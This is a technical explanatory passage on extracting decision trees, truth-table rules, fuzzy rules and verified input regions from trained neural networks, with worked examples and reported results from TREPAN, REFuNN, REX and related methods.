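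### What TREPAN's trees achieved

Craven tested TREPAN on six classification tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data. The last two columns of the table show the number of conditions in each tree, where an M-of-N test counts as N conditions.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Conditions, TREPAN | Conditions, C4.5 |
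|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 70.5 | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 24.4 | 15.5 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 68.8 | 87.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 105.5 | 7.0 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 26.3 | 35.0 |
| Party of US legislators | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 29.7 | 11.2 |

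The telephone task used groups of 20 voting networks, and each group had more than 10,000 weights and biases on average. TREPAN needed no changes to handle these groups because it uses only each group's final answer.

The promoter trees fit their networks worst and are the largest. In the 1995 experiments, with the lower limit of 15 tests, they had only 23.8 conditions on average, with 85.7% fidelity and 87.6% accuracy. The later trees had more than four times as many conditions, but their fidelity was just 3.4 percentage points higher and their accuracy was no better. According to Craven, a small tree can't imitate the promoter networks because they give significant weight to many of the 57 inputs.

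A simple fidelity figure can also make a tree look worse than it is. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that other researchers had trained to control lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. For each lift, the network decided whether to stop at the next floor or continue. The extracted tree had only four tests. It chose the same action as the network in 89.4% of situations with the traffic pattern used for the extraction, and in 90.8% and 91.9% with two other patterns. Most disagreements occurred when the network rated stopping and continuing about equally, so the choice made little difference.

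The same thing happened with a network that predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. Fidelity was close to 80% after the first test and barely rose after that. Even so, simulated trading on the tree's predictions made almost the same profits as trading on the network's, because the tree mostly disagreed with the network when the network predicted a very small change.

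Ignoring the weights may not reduce fidelity much, as ECLAIRE's results on the medical and physics tasks suggested. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) reports a similar comparison. A language model queried two networks that predict patient outcomes and built stand-in models for them. The mean R² between stand-in and network, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.947 from queries alone and 0.951 when the language model also had the weights. These figures measure only how closely the stand-ins match the networks, and a stand-in that matches closely may still be hard to read.

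### Extracted trees against directly trained trees

In all six of Craven's tasks, the tree fitted to the network was more accurate than the C4.5 tree fitted to the original data, by 1.6 to 8.6 points. The difference was statistically significant in four tasks. But Craven chose tasks on which networks do better than trees, so the results don't show how the two trees would compare on a typical data set.

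The comparison with C4.5 is also uneven, because TREPAN can use M-of-N tests and C4.5 can't. Craven therefore included a third program, ID2-of-3+, which learns M-of-N trees directly from data. TREPAN was more accurate than ID2-of-3+ on five of the six tasks, significantly so on three. On the sixth, word stress, ID2-of-3+ was significantly more accurate (85.3% against 83.9%), though it used 258 conditions to TREPAN's 69. Craven attributes this loss mostly to the size limit on TREPAN's trees. M-of-N tests alone therefore can't explain TREPAN's advantage over C4.5.

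Part of TREPAN's fidelity to the network comes from the extra inputs it generates for the network to label. When Craven restricted TREPAN to the training examples, still labelled by the network, fidelity clearly fell on the heart disease, word stress and promoter data. It hardly changed on the protein-coding DNA data, which already had plenty of examples, or on the legislator data.

In his Manchester Metropolitan University thesis, *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, Dancey (2008) reached a similar conclusion. His program ExTree also generates new inputs and has the network label them. In tests on 16 real-world data sets, he found that his methods could extract trees that were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data and that closely matched the network's answers. On an artificial problem with a sine-shaped boundary, fidelity and accuracy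 rose as ExTree generated more inputs.

Extraction therefore seems worth trying when a network is clearly more accurate than a tree trained directly on the data. There is much less reason to expect a gain when the two are about equally accurate, because the network's answers are then no better than the tree's. The network's labels also don't help if the tree learner can't find the pattern in them, as happened with C5.0 on the ten-input XOR task.

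### Querying every possible input

If all inputs are yes/no, a program can in principle avoid sampling by asking the network about every combination. The result is a truth table, which describes the network exactly. For the earlier unit with three weights of 4 and a bias of −6, the table has eight rows, and the unit fires in four of them:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
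| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is already a rule with three conditions. To simplify the rules, the program looks for two rows that differ in only one input and merges them, dropping that input. The first and last rows differ only in x₃, so they merge into "if x₁ and x₂, then the unit fires". Merging the last row with each of the other two gives two more rules, and these three are the same ones the subset search found from the weights. This procedure is called the tabular or Quine–McCluskey method. It can't shorten every table. Eight-input parity keeps all 128 of its rules, because changing any one input changes the answer, so no two "yes" rows can merge.

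Testing every combination of n inputs takes 2ⁿ queries, which grows as fast as the unlimited subset search. A network that classifies a million combinations per second would need about a second for 20 inputs, almost five hours for 34, and about 36 years for 50. There are even more possible rules to test than input combinations. Craven and Shavlik point out in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* that each input can appear in a rule, appear negated, or be absent, which gives 3ⁿ possible antecedents, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs.

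In *Exact and Approximate Rule Extraction from Neural Networks with Boolean Features*, Mereani and Howe (2019) extracted rules both exactly and approximately from networks that detect cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. The inputs were yes/no features of a script, such as whether it contains the word "alert" or a particular symbol. They trained the networks on 19,122 files and tested them on another 24,096.

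For a network that used 16 features to classify scripts as harmless or malicious, the full table of inputs and answers had 65,536 rows. Simplifying the table produced 2,560 rules that described the harmless scripts, and any script that matched none of them was counted as malicious. These rules give the same answer as the network on every possible input, and the network was 99.78% accurate.

Mereani and Howe's main network used 34 features, so its full table would have had about 17 billion rows. They instead built tables for only the most informative features. For each row, they took 1,024 training examples, replaced the values of the chosen features with those in the row, and ran the modified examples through the network. They used the network's most common answer as the row's entry.

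| Features in the table | Rules after simplification | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 91.96% | 18 seconds |
| 4 | 3 | 98.95% | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 29 | 98.13% | 6.5 minutes |
| 10 | 62 | 99.15% | 2.2 hours |
| 12 | 229 | 99.82% | 8.5 hours |
| 16 | 2,488 | 99.90% | 5.6 days |

Three rules already classify almost 99% of the test files correctly, mainly because many attacks in this collection contain "alert" and harmless scripts rarely do. The last table took about 67 million queries. Its rules were as accurate as the 34-feature network (99.88%) and made 24 mistakes, compared with 53 for the network trained on the same 16 features. Mereani and Howe don't report fidelity, but with error rates of 0.12% and 0.10%, the network and the rules can disagree on at most 0.22% of the test files.

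A person can look up which rule classified a particular script, but Mereani and Howe do not establish whether anyone could understand thousands of such rules together.

### Different samples, different trees

Unless a method queries every input, its result depends on which inputs it uses. For example, the two-input unit from the start answers "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. A tree with the single test "x₁ > 0.5" agrees with the unit on 75% of the square, and so does a tree with the single test "x₂ > 0.5". With an evenly spread sample, either test can look better by chance, so one sample can give a tree that uses only x₁ and another a tree that uses only x₂. The two trees have the same fidelity, but they give different answers on half of the square.

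In larger trees, a different first test also changes the data used for every test below it. *Approximation Trees* (2018) measured how much extracted trees vary, using a random forest (a model made up of many decision trees) rather than a neural network. The study extracted a tree from the same forest 100 times, generating new inputs each time. The tree's structure varied, but it became much more stable as the limit on generated inputs rose from 10,000 towards a million. More inputs don't always solve the problem. In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022), the same method did not produce a stable structure over 100 repetitions on breast cancer data.

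Random forests allow an exact alternative. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the forest for every input. The algorithm works through the regions that the forest's tests create, so the result doesn't depend on a sample. But the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

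A tree can be stable and still describe the model badly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested small models fitted to a black box's answers around one input at a time, so its results don't carry over directly to trees for a whole network. In these tests, ordinary decision trees were often almost perfectly stable, but on a diabetes data set their R² with the black box was 0.562, compared with 0.920 for a more flexible kind of tree. According to the study, much of the stability came from the simpler models' inflexibility.

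A larger sample reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct for drawing inputs from the wrong distribution. When Craven had TREPAN draw inputs evenly from the whole input space, fidelity on real test examples fell considerably for heart disease, word stress and especially telephone faults, because TREPAN was testing parts of the space where real cases rarely occur. Mereani and Howe had the same problem when they filled in the remaining features at random, so they switched to training examples.

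Even TREPAN's usual way of drawing inputs failed on the telephone data, because many features there depend on each other and drawing them separately produced combinations that don't occur in practice. Fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95% when TREPAN used no generated inputs. In *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya instead used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly selects and recombines promising candidates, to find typical inputs for the network. They then trained a standard tree learner on a selection of these inputs.

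A tree can at least show which of its rules are less reliable. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for asking logical questions about decision trees, gives each leaf of an extracted tree a fidelity, the estimated probability that the original model would give the same answer as the leaf for inputs that reach it. A reader can trust a leaf with 99% fidelity more than one with 70%, provided the inputs used to estimate fidelity resemble those the network will receive.

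## How is a network rewritten as fuzzy rules?

Two kinds of method rewrite a network as fuzzy rules. Exact methods use algebra to turn the network's formula into rules that compute the same output for every input. Approximate methods choose a few words for each input, such as "low" and "high", then look for rules that use these words and usually give the network's answer. Approximate rules tend to lose some fidelity, but exact rules tend to be hard to put into words.

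### Fuzzy sets and fuzzy inference

Unlike an ordinary set, a fuzzy set can contain a value partly, to a degree given by its membership function. Fuzzy inference turns these degrees into an output.

Suppose a fan controller measures temperature and humidity. Temperature is "high" to degree 0 at 15 °C and to degree 1 at 30 °C, with a straight line in between, and "low" is 1 minus "high". Humidity is "high" to a degree equal to its percentage. The controller has two rules:

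- if temperature is high and humidity is high, then run at 100%
- if temperature is low, then run at 10%

At 24 °C and 70% humidity, temperature is high to degree 0.6 and low to degree 0.4, and humidity is high to degree 0.7. If "and" takes the smaller degree, the first rule holds to degree 0.6 and the second to degree 0.4. The controller then averages the two speeds, using the degrees as weights:

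(0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 64%

Another common choice is to have "and" multiply the degrees, so the first rule holds to degree 0.42 and the fan runs at about 56%. The two rules therefore describe different controllers depending on how "and" is defined.

In a Takagi–Sugeno–Kang system, rules end in a number or a simple formula. In a Mamdani system, the consequent is also a fuzzy set, such as "run fast". The usual way to turn these sets into a single number is to cut off each rule's output set at the rule's degree, overlay the results, and take the centre of gravity of the combined shape. For classification, picking the rule with the highest degree is often enough, as in the first section.

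To match a network unit exactly, a fuzzy system must combine conditions in a way that has the same effect as adding up the unit's inputs. Taking the smaller of two conditions' degrees of truth doesn't do this.

### Radial basis function networks

For one type of network, multiplication is enough. Each hidden unit in a radial basis function (RBF) network has a centre, and its output is highest when the input is at that centre. For two inputs, centre (c₁, c₂) and width σ, the unit computes

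exp(−((x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)²) / σ²).

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so this equals one bell curve in x₁ multiplied by another in x₂. With a centre of (0.5, 0.5), a width of 0.5 and the input (0.7, 0.4), the two curves give 0.852 and 0.961. Their product, 0.819, is the unit's output. We can therefore read the unit as the rule "if x₁ is near 0.5 and x₂ is near 0.5, then f", where f is the weight from the unit to the output.

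Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, stated this result for whole networks, "under some minor restrictions". They listed five:

1. There is one rule for each hidden unit.
2. Each rule's output is a constant.
3. The membership functions within a rule are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and have the same width.
4. "And" multiplies the degrees.
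5. The network and the fuzzy system combine their results in the same way, either by a weighted sum or by a weighted average.

Five years later, Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, argued that the list was incomplete. They started with a fuzzy system with two terms for each of two inputs, which gave four rules, and each term appeared in two of them. They converted the system into an RBF network with four hidden units, whose centres formed a rectangle. Training could then move each centre separately, so that the centres no longer formed a rectangle. Converting the network back into rules took eight membership functions instead of four. If one of the original terms was "hot", the new system had two different definitions of "hot" for the same input.

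Andersen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence needs a sixth condition, that no two rules share a membership function. Most fuzzy systems violate this condition, so they proposed a second version of the result that allows shared membership functions. This version requires the centres to stay on a grid. Each unit can have a different width for each input, but units on the same grid line must share the width for that input. Training may move a whole grid line but not an individual centre.

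In a reply printed with the comment, Jang said that the original paper covered only the calculation from input to output, not training, and that giving every rule its own membership functions avoids the problem. This answer is sufficient for rule extraction, which starts with a trained network, and the five conditions then give an exact set of rules. But the problem in the "hot" example still matters to anyone who reads the rules, because a network with 30 hidden units can produce 30 definitions of the same word.

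### The interactive-or

Most feedforward networks use sigmoid units rather than RBF units, and multiplying membership degrees doesn't reproduce a sigmoid. Benítez, Castro and Requena identified the operation that does in *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?* (1997).

Let a = sigmoid(u) and b = sigmoid(v). From the definition of the sigmoid, a/(1 − a) = eᵘ and b/(1 − b) = eᵛ. Multiplying the two equations gives

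ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b)) = eᵘ⁺ᵛ.

Since sigmoid(u + v) = eᵘ⁺ᵛ / (1 + eᵘ⁺ᵛ), we can substitute the left-hand side and simplify:

sigmoid(u + v) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

The right-hand side depends only on the two degrees a and b. Benítez and colleagues named this operation the interactive-or, and we can write it as a ∗ b. The rule sigmoid(u + v) = sigmoid(u) ∗ sigmoid(v) then turns any sum inside a sigmoid into a combination of separate conditions. (Their general term for this relation between an operation on the inputs of a function and one on its outputs is "f-duality".)

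The two-input unit from the start computes sigmoid(4(x₁ + x₂ − 1)). We can split the sum into 4x₁ − 2 and 4x₂ − 2, which gives one condition for each input. The first, sigmoid(4x₁ − 2), reaches 0.5 at x₁ = 0.5 and rises from there, so it roughly means "x₁ is above 0.5". The second means the same for x₂. For the input (0.8, 0.6):

- the first condition holds to degree sigmoid(1.2) = 0.769
- the second holds to degree sigmoid(0.4) = 0.599
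- together they give 0.769 × 0.599 / (0.769 × 0.599 + 0.231 × 0.401) = 0.832

The unit's output, sigmoid(1.6), is also 0.832. This rule matches the unit's exact output for every input, whereas the fuzzy rules in the first section matched only its class.

The interactive-or behaves differently from both "and" and "or". Two degrees above 0.5 strengthen each other (0.7 ∗ 0.7 = 0.84), and two below 0.5 weaken each other (0.3 ∗ 0.3 = 0.16). Degrees on opposite sides offset each other (0.7 ∗ 0.3 = 0.5), and a degree of exactly 0.5 has no effect. *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks* (Mantas, Puche and Mantas, 2006) illustrates this with the overall quality of a car. With an ordinary "and", one bad feature makes the whole car bad, while with an ordinary "or", one good feature makes it good. The interactive-or weighs the good features against the bad ones.

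A network with one hidden layer becomes a set of rules, one for each hidden unit. Each rule has one condition per input, joined by the interactive-or, and its consequent is the weight from that hidden unit to the output. The network's output is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the degree to which its rule applies, plus the output bias if there is one. A network with ten inputs and five hidden units becomes five rules with ten conditions each.

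This result is exact, but other exact versions exist. We could also split the example unit's sum into 4x₁ − 1 and 4x₂ − 3. The conditions would then mean roughly "x₁ is above 0.25" and "x₂ is above 0.75". At (0.8, 0.6) they hold to degrees 0.900 and 0.354, which again combine to 0.832. The unit has a threshold only for the sum, so the 0.5 in the first version isn't a threshold that the network applies to x₁.

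### Keeping the conditions within the input range

A sigmoid condition has no sharp cut-off, so to put it into words we must choose the degree at which it counts as clearly true. If we choose 0.9, the example unit's first condition becomes "x₁ is at least about 1.05". No input between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition, although the rule as a whole is still correct.

Castro, Mantas and Benítez (2002) addressed this problem in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks by Means of Fuzzy Rules*. They changed the conditions to fit the range of each input and replaced the interactive-or with a new operator that keeps the rules exact. They also extended the method to networks with more than one hidden layer.

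New conditions need a new operator, as the example unit shows. Making both conditions twice as steep moves the 0.9 point for x₁ from 1.05 to about 0.77, which is inside the range. But the interactive-or would then give sigmoid(3.2) = 0.961 at (0.8, 0.6) instead of 0.832, so the new operator has to undo the extra steepness.

### Two rules based on similarity

Every rule in these versions still contains every input. The 2006 method by Mantas and colleagues has only two rules, one for each class, with one condition per hidden unit and one for the output bias. It works for networks with one hidden layer and two classes, where the sign of the output h(x) decides the class.

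The method first replaces the sharp test "h(x) is above 0" with a fuzzy test whose degree of truth is sigmoid(k·h(x)). With k = 50, this is nearly a step from 0 to 1. Since h(x) is a sum over the hidden units, the method can then use the interactive-or to split the test into one condition per hidden unit.

These conditions would still involve weighted sums of the inputs, so Mantas and colleagues append a constant 1 to each input vector for the bias and scale the vector to length 1 before training. A hidden unit's weighted sum then depends only on the angle between the input vector and the unit's weight vector. The cosine of that angle measures how similar the two vectors are, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The conditions become "x is similar to w₁" or "x is not similar to w₂".

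Mantas and colleagues tested this on the Pima diabetes data, which has eight measurements for each of 768 people. The network had two hidden units and classified 77.60% of the training cases and 80.21% of the test cases correctly. In the extracted rules, similarity to the weight vector w₁ counts towards diabetes and similarity to w₂ counts against it. When they compared the two vectors, w₁ stood out for its large weights on glucose (12.8), body mass index (9.3) and family history of diabetes (5.8), and w₂ for a positive weight on insulin and a strongly negative one on age (−22.6). They concluded that high glucose, high body mass index and a family history point to diabetes, and that high insulin and low age point away from it.

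The two rules choose the same class as the network, but they don't contain this conclusion. A reader draws it by picking out some large weights by eye and ignoring the others, so it isn't guaranteed to be faithful to the network. This is easy with two hidden units of eight weights each (plus biases), but with 100 units the reader would have to compare 100 weight vectors.

### The all-permutations rule base

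*Are Artificial Neural Networks White Boxes?* (Kolman and Margaliot, 2005) gives an exact version that needs no special operator. This version uses ordinary multiplication for "and" and has a separate rule for every combination of "large" and "small" across the hidden units.

Suppose a network has two hidden tanh units with input sums u₁ and u₂, and its output is 2·tanh(u₁) + 1·tanh(u₂). For either sum u, let "u is large" hold to degree sigmoid(2u) and "u is small" to degree 1 − sigmoid(2u). The first degree minus the second is exactly tanh(u).

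Suppose that for some input, u₁ is large to degree 0.8 and u₂ is large to degree 0.3. The rule base has four rules:

| u₁ | u₂ | Output of the rule | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | large | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| large | small | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| small | large | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| small | small | −2 − 1 = −3 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |

The average output, weighted by the degrees, is 0.72 + 0.56 − 0.06 − 0.42 = 0.8. The network computes 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 1 × (0.3 − 0.7), which is also 0.8. The two results always agree because the four degrees add up to 1 and each unit's contribution can be averaged separately.

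Kolman and Margaliot also used the equivalence in the other direction, to build existing knowledge into a network. However, a network with m hidden units needs 2ᵐ rules, or 1,024 for ten units. The terms u₁ and u₂ are also weighted sums of all the inputs, so "u₁ is large" is a condition on a combination of inputs that may have no name. For the Pima network, this version would have four rules about two such sums, compared with two rules about eight measurements in the 1997 version.

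### Networks that are logical formulas

All these rewritings accept whatever weights training has produced. Another approach restricts the weights so that each unit is already a logical operation. It uses Łukasiewicz logic, a many-valued logic in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are:

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

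*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) builds on the observation that some network units compute exactly these operations. These units add up their weighted inputs and a bias, then cut the result off below 0 and above 1. With two inputs, both weighted 1, a unit computes "x₁ and x₂" if its bias is −1 and "x₁ or x₂" if its bias is 0. A weight of −1 negates an input. With p weights of 1 and n weights of −1, a bias of 1 − p produces an "and" of all the conditions, and a bias of n produces an "or".

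The Łukasiewicz formula has the same diagonal boundary as the example unit, because "x₁ and x₂" holds to a degree above 0 exactly when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1.

By McNaughton's theorem (1951), a function whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1 has a Łukasiewicz formula if and only if it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with whole-number coefficients. A network with weights such as 0.37 therefore normally has no exact formula, and training has to push every weight to −1, 0 or 1.

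Leandro compares three ways of getting whole-number weights. The first is a corrected version of the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm that he used in 2009, which converges quickly but doesn't always produce whole numbers. The second rounds the weights whenever the network computes an output, while training continues to adjust an unrounded copy. The third adds a penalty that is smallest when the weights are −1, 0 or 1.

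He also shows how to make the networks deeper with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The unit that performs this addition has two inputs with weights of 1, so it is an "and" if its bias is −1 and an "or" if its bias is 0. With these connections, the first method reached whole-number weights in nine of ten trials on heart disease data, compared with none of ten without them. Units in the layers between these adding units may still not have an exact formula, in which case the method has to search for the closest one.

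The best result came from MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots. In one trial, the network became the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each name stands for one particular value of that feature. It correctly classified 97.2% of the test cases. Leandro blames the remaining 2.8% on noise in the data, but the standard MONK-3 test set has no noise. The true rule accepts robots whose body isn't octagonal and whose jacket isn't blue, as well as any robot with a green jacket and a sword. A formula that covers only the first part gets 12 of the 432 test cases wrong, which is also 2.8%.

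The other trials were much worse. On the three MONK's problems, the best method's average accuracy was 60.0%, 70.4% and 71.4%, whereas Alexander and Mozer's ordinary networks reached 97–100%. Leandro also reports 85.0% accuracy for a heart disease formula that uses only five of the 22 inputs. The formula combines two groups of reassuring signs, such as low blood pressure and no blocked vessels, and predicts disease when neither group holds to a high enough degree. This result is not typical of the training method, which averaged 60.0% on the same data set with no variation across ten trials, because the networks gave every patient the same answer.

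Łukasiewicz networks therefore offer exact and fairly short formulas when training succeeds, but so far it has rarely succeeded. They also can't be used to explain an existing network, because the restrictions apply during training.

### Choosing the words first

Approximate methods start by defining the vocabulary, typically by covering each input's range with overlapping triangles. For an input between 0 and 1, "low" might peak at 0, "medium" at 0.5 and "high" at 1, with each triangle falling to 0 at the peak of the next. A value of 0.8 is then high to degree 0.6 and medium to degree 0.4.

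A simple way to extract rules is to query the network and turn each output into a candidate rule. For the input (0.8, 0.6), the example unit outputs "yes". The best-fitting terms are "high" for x₁ (membership 0.6) and "medium" for x₂ (membership 0.8), so the candidate rule is "if x₁ is high and x₂ is medium, then yes", with a strength of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If several candidates have the same antecedent but different classes, the method keeps the strongest.

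The method loses fidelity where such conflicts occur. The input (0.6, 0.5) produces the rule "if x₁ is medium and x₂ is medium, then yes" with a strength of 0.8. The input (0.4, 0.45) produces a rule with the same antecedent but the conclusion "no", with a strength of 0.72. The method keeps the "yes" rule, even though the unit's boundary runs through the middle of the area the rule covers and "no" is correct on the other side. Using more terms makes each area smaller, but the number of possible rules grows quickly, so practical methods keep only a selection.

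### REFuNN

Kasabov (1996), in *Learning fuzzy rules and approximate reasoning in fuzzy neural networks*, makes this selection by examining the weights. His algorithm, REFuNN, works on a network whose inputs are not raw measurements but the degrees to which statements such as "petal length is large" are true. The network's outputs are also fuzzy terms, and each hidden unit stands for a possible rule.

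Such networks are common in fuzzy rule extraction. In their survey *Neuro-fuzzy Rule Generation*, Mitra and Hayashi (2000) treat extracting rules and refining them as parts of one subject, because a fuzzy network can start from a specialist's rough rules and improve them in training.

After ordinary training, REFuNN keeps only the connections whose weights exceed a threshold. For connections into a hidden unit, the threshold is the total input the unit needs to fire, divided by the number of input variables. For example, if the unit needs a total of 5 and there are four input variables, the threshold is 1.25. The surviving connections form weighted rules. If a single condition has a weight above the full total, it can trigger the rule alone, so REFuNN also writes a separate rule with only that condition. It can then drop the weights to produce ordinary fuzzy rules.

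Kasabov's example is the Iris data set, which contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. He used 120 flowers for training and 30 for testing, and described each measurement with the terms "small", "medium" and "large". One hidden unit had weights of 8.8 for large petal length and 10.8 for large petal width, and two smaller weights for the sepals. Each petal weight alone exceeded the required total of 5, so REFuNN produced the rule "if petal length is large, then Virginica" and the same rule for petal width. It also produced a longer rule with all four conditions. The longer rule is redundant if "and" takes the smallest degree among the conditions and the strongest rule determines the species, because it can never hold to a higher degree than the shorter ones.

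The network classified all 30 test flowers correctly. The simple rules classified 27 correctly, got one Virginica wrong, and left two others tied between classes. Since the network made no mistakes, the rules' fidelity was also 27 out of 30, or 90%. When Kasabov used five terms for each measurement, the rules got all 30 right, but he needed far more rules. He explains that dropping the weights loses information and that using more terms can make up for it. With only 30 test flowers, though, a difference of three is weak evidence.

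Part of the lost information is how "and" combines conditions. In the network, a strong condition can make up for a weak one, so Kasabov describes the "and" in his rules as "mutual support" between conditions. Taking the smallest degree removes this effect, while the interactive-or would preserve it.

### REX

REFuNN's terms are fixed before training. *Extraction of Fuzzy Rules from Trained Neural Network Using Evolutionary Algorithm* (Markowska-Kaczmar and Trelak, 2003) presents REX, a pedagogical method that searches for the terms and the rules at the same time and works with ordinary inputs.

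REX starts with 20 random candidates, each a complete set of rules and membership functions. The membership functions are triangles. Each triangle begins at the previous active peak and ends at the next, so a candidate stores only the position of each peak. Every rule, condition and triangle also has a switch to turn it off. In each round, REX changes some candidates at random, swaps rules and groups of triangles between others, and favours the candidates with the highest scores.

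To score a candidate, REX runs the training inputs through its rules and through the network. "And" takes the smallest degree, and the strongest rule decides the class. The score is

β · agree · k(disagree) + χ · agree · k(uncovered) + δ · k(conditions) + ε · k(triangles),

where "agree", "disagree" and "uncovered" are numbers of inputs, "conditions" and "triangles" are the numbers in use, and β, χ, δ and ε set the importance of each part. The function k(x) is 1/x, or 2 if x is 0. If 80 inputs agree, reducing the disagreements from two to one raises the first part from 40β to 80β, and removing the last one raises it further, to at least 160β. The last two parts reward shorter descriptions.

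Markowska-Kaczmar and Trelak tested REX on three standard data sets and averaged the results of five runs:

| Data set | Inputs | Rules | Fidelity | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 3.8 | 98.67% | 96.66% |
| Wine | 13 | 4 | 90.98% | 99.40% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 3 | 95.97% | 95.16% |

Three rules is a very short description of a network with 30 inputs, but the wine result is less impressive. The network was wrong on 0.60% of the wines, so rules that agree with it on 90.98% can be correct on at most about 91.6%. SLAVE2, a program that learns fuzzy rules directly from data, reached 96.76% with 5.2 rules. Markowska-Kaczmar and Trelak warn against a full comparison, but on these figures someone who only wanted accurate fuzzy rules for wine would do better without the network.

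The Iris rules also show that little of the fuzziness may remain. One of the rule sets used three triangles for petal length, with peaks at 2.5, 2.6 and 6.8 cm. Because the strongest rule wins, the result depends mostly on where neighbouring triangles cross, which is at 2.55 and 4.7 cm, halfway between their peaks. The triangles therefore act much like two ordinary thresholds. Markowska-Kaczmar and Trelak point out that the values are close to those in the yes/no rules of another method, Full-RE. The middle term is also hard to name, because it peaks at 2.6 cm but wins up to 4.7 cm.

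### Matching the method to the network

The best approximate method depends largely on the inputs and on the shape of the network's boundary. Two terms per input are enough for yes/no inputs, because "low" and "high" can stand for 0 and 1, but are often too few for continuous inputs. In the Iris data, for example, medium petals indicate Versicolor, and a vocabulary of "small" and "large" has no term for them.

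Some methods rank possible rules by the network's partial derivatives, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes. This can fail when inputs interact. A smooth version of XOR is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, and its derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − 2x₂. Raising x₁ therefore raises the output when x₂ is below ½ and lowers it when x₂ is above ½. The derivative averages to zero over the unit square, so the ranking would treat x₁ as irrelevant even though the output depends on it.

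Decision trees avoid both problems, because they choose their own thresholds and can test one input after another. A method can grow trees from the network's layers, as DeepRED does, and then place the membership functions so that those of neighbouring terms cross at the trees' thresholds. If a tree splits petal length at 2.5 and 4.8 cm, for example, these values become the borders between "small", "medium" and "large". This works well when a few thresholds separate the classes. When the classes overlap or the boundary is slanted, the trees for different classes produce many thresholds that don't coincide. Merging them into a few shared terms moves the borders, so the rules classify inputs near the borders differently from the network.

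## How are the input regions that get the same answer found?

Some region-based methods prove that the network gives the same answer throughout a box of inputs, and others calculate the exact polytopes where it gives each answer. Such a proof also covers untested inputs, whereas a tree fitted to samples can be wrong between those samples.

### Proving a box

The example unit computes sigmoid(4(x₁ + x₂ − 1)), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose we want to prove that it answers "yes" whenever x₁ is at least 0.7 and x₂ is at least 0.5. Both weights are positive, so the sum is smallest when both inputs are at their lower limits:

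4 × (0.7 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.8

The output is therefore at least sigmoid(0.8), or about 0.69, everywhere in the box. One calculation settles the answer for infinitely many inputs. (For an input with a negative weight, we would use the upper limit instead.)

Interval propagation extends this idea to whole networks. It calculates the lowest and highest possible output of each unit in the first hidden layer, treats these limits as a box of inputs for the next layer, and continues until it reaches the output. If even the lowest possible output counts as "yes", the rule holds for the whole original input box.

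These limits are always correct, but they can be much too wide. For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that both compute sigmoid(4x − 2). Its output, h₁ − h₂, is always 0. Interval propagation limits each hidden unit to between 0.12 and 0.88, then combines the highest value of one with the lowest value of the other. This gives output limits of −0.76 and 0.76, although reaching either would require x to be 0 and 1 at the same time.

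This problem is called the dependency effect. *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder, 2009) identifies it and heavy computation as the two major drawbacks of interval analysis. Smaller boxes reduce the effect. If x lies between 0.5 and 0.6, both hidden units also lie between about 0.5 and 0.6, and the limits on the output shrink to about ±0.1. But cutting each input's range into ten parts gives ten boxes for one input and ten billion for ten inputs.

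### Validity interval analysis

Thrun's validity interval analysis avoids much of this looseness by working backwards as well as forwards. It assumes the opposite of the rule it wants to prove and looks for a contradiction:

1. Give every unit an interval. The inputs get the limits of the box, the output gets the range that would break the rule, and each hidden unit starts with the full range from 0 to 1.
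2. Undo the activation function. The sigmoid always rises, so limits on a unit's output translate into limits on its sum. An output between 0.5 and 0.88, for example, means a sum between 0 and 2. All the conditions that connect two layers are now linear inequalities.
3. Go forwards. For each unit in the later layer, find the lowest and highest sum that these inequalities allow, and tighten the unit's interval if possible. Linear programming, a standard technique for finding the extremes of a linear expression, does this exactly.
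4. Go backwards. Tighten the intervals in the earlier layer in the same way.
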